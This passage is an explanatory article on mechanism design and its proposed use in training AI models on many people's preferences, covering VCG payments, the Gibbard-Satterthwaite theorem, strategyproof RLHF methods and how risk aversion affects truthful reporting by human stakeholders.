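# How Risk Aversion, Budgets, Correlated Preferences and Bounded Rationality Weaken Truthful Mechanisms for AI Alignment

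## What a truthful mechanism promises, and what it assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for collective decisions when people hold information that others can't check. A bidder knows what a painting is worth to her, and each resident of a town knows how much he wants a bridge. Any of them may gain by reporting something false. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and often payments. The field's main question is which goals such a rule can achieve when everyone reports whatever suits them best. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the foundations of mechanism design.

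AI developers face the same difficulty when they train a model on many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. These people disagree, and some of them have a stake in the result. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists strategic annotation as a hazard, meaning that annotators may give a pattern of answers they think will serve them instead of their opinion. Several researchers have proposed truthful mechanisms as a remedy, to make honest reporting every stakeholder's best strategy. A stakeholder here is any person or group whose reported preferences help decide how the system behaves. The proofs assume that stakeholders are indifferent to risk, can pay any bill, act alone, know what they want and see where their interest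 lies. Real people fit these assumptions badly, so it matters which guarantee depends on which assumption.

### Types, reports and kinds of honesty

Economists call a person's private information their type. In the settings that matter here, the type is how much the person values each option. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), Hurwicz originally defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. A direct mechanism is the special case in which each message is a report of the sender's type.

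A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (also "strategyproof" or just "truthful") if honest reporting is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. A stakeholder can therefore choose a report without any beliefs about the others. Under a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism, honest reporting is best only on average, and only if the stakeholder has correct beliefs about the others and they are honest too. A mechanism may also use chance, for example by drawing lots between two assistants. It is truthful in expectation if honesty gives the highest average payoff over the draw, and universally truthful if honesty would still be best for someone who knew the result of the draw in advance.

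Under the revelation principle, a more elaborate procedure, such as one with several rounds of bidding, can't achieve more in equilibrium than asking people for their types. Suppose that such a procedure reaches a certain result when everyone plays their best strategy. The designer can then build a direct mechanism that asks each person for their type and plays that strategy on their behalf. Lying to it would amount to playing the wrong strategy in the original procedure, so honesty is best. Therefore, if no truthful direct mechanism can reach some goal, no mechanism of any kind can reach it in the same type of equilibrium. But the principle guarantees only that an honest equilibrium exists, and people may end up in a different one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cautions that a mechanism may have several equilibria, some much worse than the one its designer had in mind.

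### Why voting alone fails

Suppose a developer asks users to vote for a cautious, moderate or permissive assistant, and the one with the most votes wins. A user who ranks them permissive, moderate, cautious, and who expects the permissive one to lose, does better to vote for the moderate one. Other voting rules create other reasons to misreport preferences, and Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no voting rule removes them all. Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975.

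The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that pick one option from people's rankings without using chance. If there are at least three options, people can hold any ranking, and every option wins under some set of rankings, then any truthful rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's favourite always wins. The problem doesn't arise with only two options, because majority vote is then truthful.

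Nisan's textbook proof, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, relies on Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem on collective rankings. Nisan turns any truthful voting rule into a collective ranking of all the options by moving each pair in turn to the top of everyone's list and ranking the winner above the loser. Because the rule is truthful, this ranking must respect unanimous preferences and order each pair without regard to the other options. Arrow had shown that, with three or more options, a collective ranking can do both only if it copies one person's ranking.

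Adding chance to a voting rule helps only to a limited extent. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, found that every truthful rule that uses chance is a lottery over simple rules, in each of which either only one person can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. For instance, drawing one ballot at random is truthful, but it never selects a compromise that everybody ranks second. Restricting the preferences that people may hold can also make truthful rules possible. If everyone has a favourite point on one scale, such as a scale of caution, and likes options less the further they are from it on either side, then choosing the median of the reported favourites is truthful. However, few questions about the behaviour of an AI system fit on a single scale.

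### Money as a way round

A ranking shows that a person prefers B to A and leaves open by how much. Money supplies a measure of intensity, and it also lets a mechanism charge people for getting their way. Write $v_i(a)$ for the value in money that person $i$ places on option $a$, and $p_i$ for what $i$ pays. Person $i$ has quasi-linear utility if the payoff is

$$u_i = v_i(a) - p_i .$$

A payment of 10 then lowers the payer's utility by the same amount whichever option wins and however rich the payer is, and no budget limits what the payer can pay.

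In William Vickrey's 1961 auction, the simplest example of a truthful mechanism, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own report determines whether they win but not what they pay if they win, so they gain nothing by misreporting their value. By contrast, bidders would exaggerate if the seller gave the object free to whoever reported the highest value, and they would bid below their true value if the winner paid their own bid. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends Vickrey's idea to any collective choice by picking the option with the highest total reported value and charging each person for the loss their report causes the others.

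Suppose three groups must choose between a cautious assistant A and a permissive assistant B. Group 1 values A at 60, group 2 values B at 40, and group 3 values B at 30. Each values its less-preferred option at zero and can afford any payment the mechanism requires. VCG picks B because its total value is 70, against 60 for A. Without group 2, A would have won by 60 to 30, and the other two groups would have received a total value of 60 instead of 30. Group 2 therefore pays the difference, 30. Without group 3, A would have won by 60 to 40, so group 3 pays 20. Group 1 does not change the decision and pays nothing.

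None of the groups can gain by lying. Group 1 could make A win by reporting more than 70, but it would then pay 70, the loss to the other two groups, for something worth 60 to it. Group 2 pays 30 for B whether it reports 31, 40 or 4,000. If it reports less than 30, A wins and group 2 misses out on a net gain of 10. Group 3 is in the same position, with a threshold of 20. In effect, the other two groups' reports set the prices each group faces.

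| Group | True values | Price of A | Price of B | Net gain from A | Net gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 60, B 0 | 70 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | A 0, B 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | A 0, B 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

B is the best item on all three lists. This is no accident of the numbers, and the reason for it is the general proof that VCG is truthful. Hold fixed the reports of everyone except $i$. VCG offers $i$ each option $a$ at the price

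$$p_i(a) = \max_b \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(a),$$

where $v_j$ is what person $j$ reports. Nothing that $i$ reports enters this price. Person $i$'s net gain from option $a$ is

$$v_i(a) - p_i(a) = \sum_{j} v_j(a) - \max_b \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(b).$$

The last term does not depend on $i$'s report, so $i$ gains most from the option with the highest total value, counting $i$'s own true value. VCG selects that option when $i$ reports honestly. A lie could only change which option is selected, so it cannot increase $i$'s gain.

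Ma, Meir and Parkes, in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, state that a mechanism with payments is truthful if and only if each participant faces prices independent of their own report and the mechanism picks an option that is best for everyone at those prices. Such an option is hard to find. Quasi-linear utility makes it possible, but money alone is not enough. Ma and colleagues found that when there are two participants, three or more options, and satisfaction that may fall with payment in any continuous way, dictatorship is the only truthful mechanism that uses no chance (except to break ties), follows unanimous preferences and never pays the participants.

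### Who ends up worse off, and where the money goes

A mechanism is individually rational if nobody who reports honestly ends up with a net loss, so people would join voluntarily. VCG with the charges above has this property whenever all values are zero or more. In the example, the net gains are 0, 10 and 10.

This guarantee depends on which outcome is assigned a value of zero. Suppose A is the assistant already in use, and group 1 regards the switch to B as a loss of 60. If we record its values as 0 for A and −60 for B, the decision and all the charges stay the same, but group 1 now ends up at −60 and receives no compensation. Nisan notes that these payments do not suit cases in which options impose costs on people, and changing how a widely used AI system behaves will often impose such costs.

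Groups 2 and 3 pay a total of 50, and returning this money to the three groups in equal shares destroys the incentive to be honest. If group 1 reports 69 instead of 60, B still wins, but group 2 now pays 39 and group 3 pays 29. The total rises from 50 to 68, and group 1's third rises from about 16.7 to 22.7, so group 1 gains 6 by exaggerating.

A different payment rule would not solve this, because truthfulness leaves the designer almost no freedom over payments. With the other reports fixed, any mechanism that makes the same decisions as VCG must give group 2 option B when its value is above 30 and option A when it is below. If B cost group 2 only 25 more than A, the group would overstate a true value of 28 to get B and gain 3. If B cost 35 more, it would understate a true value of 33 to avoid the charge. Only a difference of exactly 30 removes both incentives to misreport.

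The general result, payment equivalence, is that two dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms that make the same decisions charge each person the same in every case, up to an amount that does not depend on that person's own report. This requires no beliefs about anyone, but it does require that possible valuations form a connected range, without gaps. If people could hold only whole-number values, for example, a designer could shift prices slightly without tempting anyone to lie. One consequence is that if a mechanism maximises total value, only VCG payments, adjusted by amounts that do not depend on a person's own report, make people honest. Another is that a truthful mechanism cannot recover the cost of a public project from its beneficiaries if it builds the project exactly when it is worth its cost and leaves nobody worse off.

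The decision rule is nearly as constrained. Kevin Roberts proved that if at least three options can win and people may hold any valuations, a truthful mechanism must maximise a weighted sum of reported values, plus fixed bonuses for particular options. A developer could give one group double weight or handicap a dangerous option, but could not maximise the welfare of the worst-off group and still keep people honest whatever their valuations.

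### Honesty on average

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), found a way to balance the budget by settling for the weaker, Bayesian kind of honesty. Their solution, now known as the expected-externality mechanism, replaces the harm that a report actually does to the others with the harm that it does on average, given shared beliefs about them. Each person receives the expected total value that the others get from the decision, calculated from that person's own report, and the others fund this sum in equal shares. The amount depends on one person's report alone, so the people who fund it cannot influence what they pay. Every payment goes to another participant, so the transfers add up to zero.

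Suppose group 1 values A at 60 and believes, correctly, that group 3 values B at 30 and that group 2 values B at either 20 or 40 with equal chance. The other two groups together then value B at 50 or 70. If group 1 reports 60, B wins only when the total is 70, so the others get 35 on average. If group 1 reports zero, B always wins and the others get 60 on average. Group 1 therefore pays a transfer of 25 for an honest report, and A wins half the time, which is worth 30 to group 1, for an average gain of 5. If group 1 reported more than 70, A would always win, but group 1 would pay 60 for a benefit of 60, so an honest report is best on average.

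VCG would charge group 1 differently for the same decisions: 50 when A wins, because the others then lose 50, and nothing when B wins. The average is again 25. This is an instance of revenue equivalence, which Nisan credits to Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). The result applies when valuations are private and statistically independent, people are risk-neutral (a gamble is worth its average to them), and two mechanisms make the same decisions in Bayesian equilibrium. If each person's average payment is then the same in both mechanisms at one possible valuation, such as the lowest, it is the same at all of them. In the standard example, two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids half their value if the winner pays their own bid, and their full value if the winner pays the second-highest bid, but the seller earns one third on average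 either way.

Two mechanisms can give a group the same average payoff but quite different outcomes in each case. In the example above, VCG leaves group 1 with a gain of either 10 or 0. The expected-externality mechanism charges the group 25 in both cases, so it ends up either 35 ahead or 25 behind, ignoring transfers it cannot influence. The average gain is 5 under both mechanisms, so a risk-neutral group would be indifferent between them.

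Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that the expected-externality mechanism, which Arrow also found independently, is in general incompatible with voluntary participation. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a related result in 1983 for the simplest kind of trade, between one buyer and one seller. If each side's value is private and either value might be higher, no mechanism can make honesty each side's best choice, even only on average, while also keeping participation voluntary, balancing its budget and guaranteeing every worthwhile trade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a piano whose value to each side is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible mechanism, a sale takes place only if the buyer values the piano at least 0.25 more than the seller does.

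### Which guarantee uses which assumption

- Quasi-linear utility, with enough money to pay any charge, underlies the truthfulness of VCG and of the expected-externality mechanism, and both equivalence results. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does without it, because it concerns rankings and no payments.
- Risk neutrality is necessary for the expected-externality mechanism, for revenue equivalence and for truthfulness in expectation. VCG's truthfulness and payment equivalence do not use it, since they compare payoffs case by case, and universally truthful mechanisms do not need it either.
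- Private values, meaning that each person's valuation depends only on their own information, are an assumption of all these results about payments. If a person would revise their valuation on learning what others know, there is no fixed true value for them to report.
- Revenue equivalence also needs statistically independent valuations. The expected-externality mechanism needs a compatibility condition on beliefs, which independence satisfies. Correlation alone does not affect the truthfulness of VCG.
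- Correct and shared beliefs about how valuations are distributed matter only for the Bayesian results. VCG and payment equivalence need none.
- Every guarantee assumes that people act alone. Both kinds of incentive compatibility compare one person's possible reports while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, so neither rules out a gain for two groups that lie together. *Aggregation* lists collusion among VCG's weaknesses, along with participants who pose as several people.
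- Each person must have a settled valuation and know it. Without one, "honest reporting" has no definite meaning in any of these theorems.
- People must see that honesty is their best strategy. The proofs that it is best do not need this, but any prediction that stakeholders will actually report honestly does.
- VCG's proof requires the mechanism to find the option with the highest total value exactly. With a very large set of options, that calculation can be infeasible, and payments computed from an approximate answer need not keep people honest.
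- The range of possible valuations matters in several places. Both equivalence results need a range without gaps, and VCG's promise that nobody ends up below zero needs values of zero or more. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and Roberts' theorem apply in full only where people may hold any preferences at all.

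## Truthful mechanisms proposed for training AI on many people's preferences

In ordinary RLHF, the developer fits a reward model, which is a function that scores responses, to people's comparisons and uses it to represent their preferences in training. When groups with different preferences take part, the simplest way to combine their scores is to add them up. But no group pays for its influence on the total, so a group can gain by overstating what it wants.

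### How ordinary training rewards exaggeration

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two possible responses. Each response has two features, here called humour and caution. Response A has half a unit of each, while response B has three quarters of a unit of humour and no caution. Labeller 1 cares only about humour and labeller 2 only about caution, and each gets one point of satisfaction per unit. A gives them 1 point in total and B only 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A, and labeller 1 gets 0.5. If labeller 1 instead claims to dislike caution as much as she likes humour, her reported score for A falls to zero. The reported total for A then falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give B. Labeller 1 now gets 0.75 and labeller 2 gets nothing.

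Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily prevent manipulation. MaxMin-RLHF trains a model to satisfy the least satisfied labeller as much as possible, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeller can still gain from the same lie.

A single liar can also do far more damage than this. Suppose ten of eleven labellers value one feature at 1 point per unit, and response A has 9.99 units of it. Response B has 0.1 units of a feature that only the eleventh labeller values, plus 10 units of a feature that nobody values. If the eleventh labeller claims to value the useless feature at 10 points per unit, B's reported total of 100 beats A's 99.9, and total satisfaction falls from 99.9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to prove that one strategic labeller can ruin the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate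 of average satisfaction.

A fixed rating scale limits how much people can exaggerate but doesn't remove their incentive to do so. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that a user who wants to shift the average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 may rate a response 0 or 10. People can also exaggerate when they compare pairs of responses. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people pick their preferred response more reliably the more they prefer it. Someone with a mild preference for formal responses might pick the formal one in 60% of pairs. If she picks it every time, the reward model learns that her preference is strong. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that preference training implicitly follows a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how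 many others people rank it above. Borda voters can gain by ranking their favourite's main rival last, whatever they really think of it.

### Charging groups for their influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend VCG to this problem. They imagine a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members who share a reward model. Each member values an AI model $\theta$ at $v_i(\theta)$, the average score of its responses. Every group reports its size and its reward model, and the provider looks for the model that maximises

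$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(\theta) - D(\theta),$$

where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Developers commonly use such penalties to keep a model from changing too much. Scores can't be negative, and they follow a common scale (for example, every group's top score is 1), so a group cannot simply multiply all its scores by ten.

Without payments, a group can still gain by lying in nearly every case. Theorem 4.2 covers groups that prefer some responses to others but give every response a score above zero. Whatever other groups report, such a group can always do better than honesty by lowering the score of its least favourite response. A score that is already zero can't be lowered, but Theorem 4.3 shows that, for smooth penalties, honesty is still not optimal whenever a certain measure of the group's influence on training differs from zero. Sun and colleagues argue that it nearly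 always does. Neither theorem considers the cruder lie of inflating the group's size, and both assume that the trained model keeps some chance of giving every response.

A small example shows how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The initial model gives response X or response Y with equal probability. Group 1 scores X at 100 and Y at 50, group 2 does the reverse, and each has one member. The penalty is the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a weight of 50. If both groups are honest, their preferences cancel out, the model doesn't change, and group 1 gets an expected value of 75. If group 1 instead scores Y at zero, the trained model gives X 73% of the time, and group 1's expected value by its true scores rises to 86.6.

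The payment that removes this incentive is a version of VCG's, known as the affine-maximizer payment. Let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be the objective without group $i$'s own value, so that it counts the other groups' values and the penalty. With $\theta^*$ as the model that the provider actually trains, group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_\theta W_{-i}(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

The penalty acts in the formula like one more participant whose preferences are public. In the example, if group 1 were absent, the provider would train the model towards Y and $W_{-1}$ would be 81.0. When group 1 is honest, $W_{-1}$ is 75, so group 1 pays 6.0. The lie would bring it a benefit of 11.6 but raise its payment by 17.1, to 23.1.

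Group 2 also pays 6.0 when it reports honestly, so both groups pay for a model identical to the one they started with. Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group's value minus its payment never falls below zero, where zero means getting no value from any model. Groups that already have the initial model could therefore prefer not to take part.

The provider has little freedom to charge less. If group sizes are public, payment equivalence holds for every training rule that payments can make truthful. Private sizes are harder to handle because they are whole numbers, which leaves gaps in the range of possible valuations. Sun and colleagues solve this by considering a group that scores all responses equally. Such a group has no effect on training, whatever its size, so its report connects the different sizes. Payment equivalence therefore holds for any version of the objective under which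 small changes in reports cause small changes in the trained model, including the version with the Kullback-Leibler penalty. As a result, a truthful payment rule that never pays the groups must charge at least the affine-maximizer payment in every case. The method requires an objective that is a sum, so it does not cover objectives that protect the worst-off group, such as that of MaxMin-RLHF.

Training is never exact, and the provider may work with slightly wrong scores. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for any response, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ on average by lying about its reward model. With scores between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, the maximum gain is 0.02 per member, or 2% of the most any model could be worth to that member. Sun and colleagues suggest that groups will tend to be honest if finding a good lie takes more effort than the gain is worth.

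Computing the payments takes one extra training run per group, because the provider must train a model without group $i$ to find out how well the others would have done without it. Sun and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The first is to use the best alternative among the intermediate models saved during the main run. This needs no further training, but those models depend on group $i$'s own report, so the proof of truthfulness no longer applies. The second is to stop each extra run early, which keeps the mechanism truthful but can make some payments negative, so that the provider pays the group.

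The researchers tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B with two groups. In one task, group 1 wanted harmless answers and group 2 wanted funny ones; in the other, group 1 wanted faithful summaries and group 2 wanted good ones. Existing reward models represented the groups' preferences, and the group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To reduce training, the researchers chose among blends of two models, each trained for one of the groups. They then computed group 1's payoff from two kinds of lies: overstating its size, and subtracting some of the other group's scores from its own. Both lies gave group 1 a model it valued more, but the payments more than cancelled the gain. The payment formula makes honesty optimal by construction, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies benefit a group when there are no payments. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show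 whether real groups would notice that honesty is best.

### When the best answer is out of reach

VCG requires finding the option with the highest total value, but no developer can search through every possible language model or every possible text. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject VCG for this reason. If the search misses a better option, a participant gains from any false report that steers the search towards it.

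Their alternative, MOSAIC, is an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply to a user. The objective has the same form as in RLHF: the advertisers' total reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model that serves the user. The ideal is to draw each reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big),$$

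where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, $r_i(y)$ is its value to advertiser $i$, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. MOSAIC approximates this in three steps:

1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser scores the candidates.
3. The auction draws one candidate at random, with odds that follow the formula above after a correction for how likely the model was to write each candidate.

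The result approaches the ideal as the number of candidates grows, but advertisers have no reason to lie even when there are few candidates. The draw is exactly optimal for the smaller problem of choosing among the available candidates, and payments based on a theorem by Jean-Charles Rochet make honesty the best strategy in that problem.

This is truthfulness in expectation, because advertisers pay before they know which reply the auction will draw. Soumalias and colleagues also could not guarantee that every advertiser gains by taking part, since a reply may hurt an advertiser whether or not it participates. They guarantee only that an advertiser gets zero if it values every candidate at zero, and does not lose on average if it values none of them negatively. Another weakness is that the best version of MOSAIC uses advertisers' descriptions of themselves to write the candidates. The proof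 takes the candidates as given, so someone has to check that the descriptions are accurate. In 1,250 simulated auctions with two invented advertisers each, using 20 candidates nearly matched the ideal.

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps VCG instead, but bases payments on estimated values. This limits, rather than eliminates, what advertisers can gain by lying when the chosen outcome is close to the best one.

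Another practical obstacle is that few people can write down a reward model. Park, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed an early truthful mechanism for labellers who state their opinions as probabilities. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask even less of participants, who only compare pairs of options. A planner estimates each participant's costs from their own answers and then applies VCG to the estimates.

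Suppose each participant answers $K$ questions and $d$ features determine their costs. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$, so halving this limit takes about four times as many questions. The same limit applies to how much an honest participant can lose by taking part. The proof assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known degree of randomness. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market where households offer to shift their heating or laundry to other times. They did not test it on a language model.

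### Honesty without payments

Charging people for a say in how an AI system behaves may be impractical or unacceptable. But without payments, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove that, with $k$ labellers, any fully truthful RLHF method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

The proof uses cases in which each of $k$ labellers values their first and second choices at about 1 and everything else at about zero. A truthful method that always follows one labeller may pick that person's favourite, which is worth nothing to anybody else, even though their second choice is everybody else's first. The total value is then 1 when it could have been almost $k$. Lotteries don't help, because if everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, a truthful lottery almost never picks that second choice,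 and the total is again about 1. With ten labellers, a truthful method could lose 90% of the achievable welfare. This is a limit on guarantees, and typical losses may be much smaller.

To escape the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the achievable combinations of average features form a box (a hyperrectangle), so the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best model for any set of weights then has the maximum of every feature with a positive weight and the minimum of every feature with a negative one. This splits the decision into a separate choice between more and less of each feature, and a majority vote between two options is truthful.

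Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Each labeller compares $n$ pairs of responses.
2. For each labeller, the algorithm finds the weights that make their answers most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
3. It draws a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the answers.
4. It takes the median weight for each feature across labellers, for every combination of weights in these regions.
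5. It rates each possible model by the lowest average reward that any of these medians gives it, and picks the model with the highest rating.

The median is what discourages exaggeration. If three labellers give caution weights of −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third labeller claims a weight of 50. The method would be exactly truthful if it knew the reported weights. Because it has to estimate them, an error can flip the sign of a median, and a labeller might exploit that. With $d$ features and high probability, the gain from lying is at most of the order of

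$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithmic terms. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when the questions given to labeller $i$ reveal less about some of the models that could result. On the same terms, the loss in average welfare compared with the best model is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the questions cover the best model. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, so each of them must also answer more questions.

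The first term relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around their average, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labellers give caution a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so maximizing welfare requires more caution, but the median is −1 no matter how many people take part. The box assumption is also strong, because it requires the developer to set caution and detail separately, and an assistant that refuses more questions out of caution will also give fewer detailed answers.

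Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, drop the box and study the choices a model will make once people use it. They also assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features. For every pair of responses, they record how the two differ in features and how often the model picks one over the other. Averaging over all pairs gives a list of numbers they call the model's impact. A person's welfare is the weighted sum of these numbers, using that person's weights, so a model's impact is enough to calculate anyone's welfare.

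Welfare then adds up across pairs of responses, and people can vote on each pair separately. If an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. One rule that meets this condition is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can replace the lottery with a single model whose random answers give each person the same average welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired.

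They also prove that pooled RLHF can be truthful if labellers always choose the response they prefer, even when they barely prefer it, and if the questions in training match those in use. Such labellers can't exaggerate because they already give the most extreme answers possible. On average, the trained model acts as if it picked a labeller at random for each question and followed that labeller's preference. The result doesn't cover a labeller whose honest answers vary with the strength of her preference, such as the one above who picks formal responses 60% of the time. She still gains by answering more consistently than she honestly would.

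Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship, which ignores strength of preference, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong opposite one. They did not find this extreme pattern in four sets of real choices, including comparisons of chatbot responses by 2,387 annotators, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of welfare in them. Some annotators still did worse than they would have under a model that chose at random, as some did under RLHF and the welfare-maximising model. The test used recorded choices, so it measured welfare but not whether people would be honest under the mechanism.

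### Earning influence through accuracy

Hao and Duan reward labellers with future influence instead of money. Each labeller reports the probability that one response is better than another. The system averages these reports, trains the model, and later learns which response was in fact better. It then updates each labeller's weight:

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}),$$

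where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a labeller believes that the probability is $q$ but reports $r$. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $r$ equals $q$. With a belief of 60%, an honest report has an expected error of 0.24, and a report of 100% has one of 0.40.

Truthfulness depends on the exact formula for updating weights. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, show that Hedge, a standard learning rule that shrinks weights exponentially with the same squared error, is not truthful. Their own rule also learns which labellers are accurate. Over $T$ rounds, its total error exceeds that of the most accurate labeller by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. In 2024 they argued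 that taking the median of the reports is not truthful in this setting. The 2026 version drops that claim and instead criticises the median because it never gives full weight to the most accurate labeller.

This approach depends on a correct answer that the system can check later, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was free, the 2026 examples. No later observation will settle a disagreement about how cautious an assistant should be. The proof also assumes that labellers want influence for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the trained model does, and someone who wants a particular result may accept a lower weight later in exchange for moving the average now. Finally, labellers must care only about their expected total weight. Hao and Duan say the result is difficult to extend to people who also care how their weight varies over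 time.

### What each proposal assumes about people

| Proposal | Money | Randomness | Rationality | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Quasi-linear utility, no budget limits | Groups judge errors in training by their average effect | Each group knows its own scores for all responses | Members of a group agree, and groups report separately |
| Soumalias and colleagues (MOSAIC) | Quasi-linear utility, no budget limits | Advertisers judge the random draw by its average result | Each advertiser can score every candidate | Advertisers report separately |
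| Landolt and colleagues | Quasi-linear utility, no budget limits | A small chance remains that the limits on gains and losses fail | Fixed costs, with random errors in answers of a known size | Participants answer separately |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None | Labellers judge models by their average reward | Fixed preferences over known features, with random errors in answers | Labellers answer separately |
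| Wojtowicz and colleagues (random dictatorship) | None | People judge by average welfare if one model replaces the lottery | Fixed preferences over known features, which people can report exactly | People report separately |
| Hao and Duan | None, since influence is the reward | Labellers care only about their expected total weight | Labellers hold definite beliefs and want influence | Labellers report separately |

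## Risk aversion

Many people would take 40 for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 50 on average. Economists describe this attitude with a utility function $u$, which turns a person's final wealth into satisfaction. More wealth always means more satisfaction, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the graph of $u$ is concave. With square-root utility, for instance, an even chance of 100 or nothing gives an average utility of 5, the same as having 25 for certain. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that, under a concave function, a gamble is never better than receiving its average for certain:

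$$\mathbf{E}[u(x)] \le u(\mathbf{E}[x]).$$

A risk-averse person with wealth $w$ still values decisions in money, but maximizes the average of $u(w+v_i-p_i)$ rather than of $v_i-p_i$.

### Why VCG survives

Risk aversion does not affect honesty under VCG. Once everyone has reported, the decision and the charges are certain, and honesty leaves a person with at least as much money as any lie would. More money is better whatever the shape of $u$, so honesty is best whatever the others report. It is therefore also best on any average over their reports, even if the person has no idea what those will be.

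Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2011), in *Mechanism Design and Risk Aversion*, point out that a designer who uses a dominant-strategy mechanism of this kind needs to know only that people's utility functions never fall as money rises. If a mechanism is truthful only in expectation or only in the Bayesian sense, the designer cannot, in general, even check honesty without knowing those functions.

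The argument assumes that people know what each decision is worth to them. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction will learn only after paying whether the object is worth 50 or nothing, with equal chance. A risk-neutral bidder would bid 25. A bidder with wealth 30 and square-root utility would bid about 19.8, the price at which she is indifferent between buying and not buying. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, prove more generally that more risk-averse bidders bid less when the value of winning is uncertain and the result of losing is known, because a higher bid mainly adds exposure to a risky win. The risk-averse bidder is still bidding truthfully, since the uncertain object is worth about 19.8 to her, but a developer who reads her bid as the object's average value will underestimate that value.

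### When the mechanism draws lots

Suppose a mechanism charges a person 20 if she reports a value of at least 40 for her preferred assistant, then gives her a 50% chance of getting it. If she reports less, she pays nothing and has no chance of getting it. This mechanism is truthful in expectation, because a 50% chance of getting the assistant has an expected value above 20 exactly when the assistant is worth more than 40 to her.

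A person who values it at 50 gains 5 on average by being honest. If her wealth is 30, she ends up with either 60 or 10. With square-root utility, her average utility is about 5.454. If she reports a value below 40, she keeps her 30 for certain and her utility is 5.477, so she does better to under-report.

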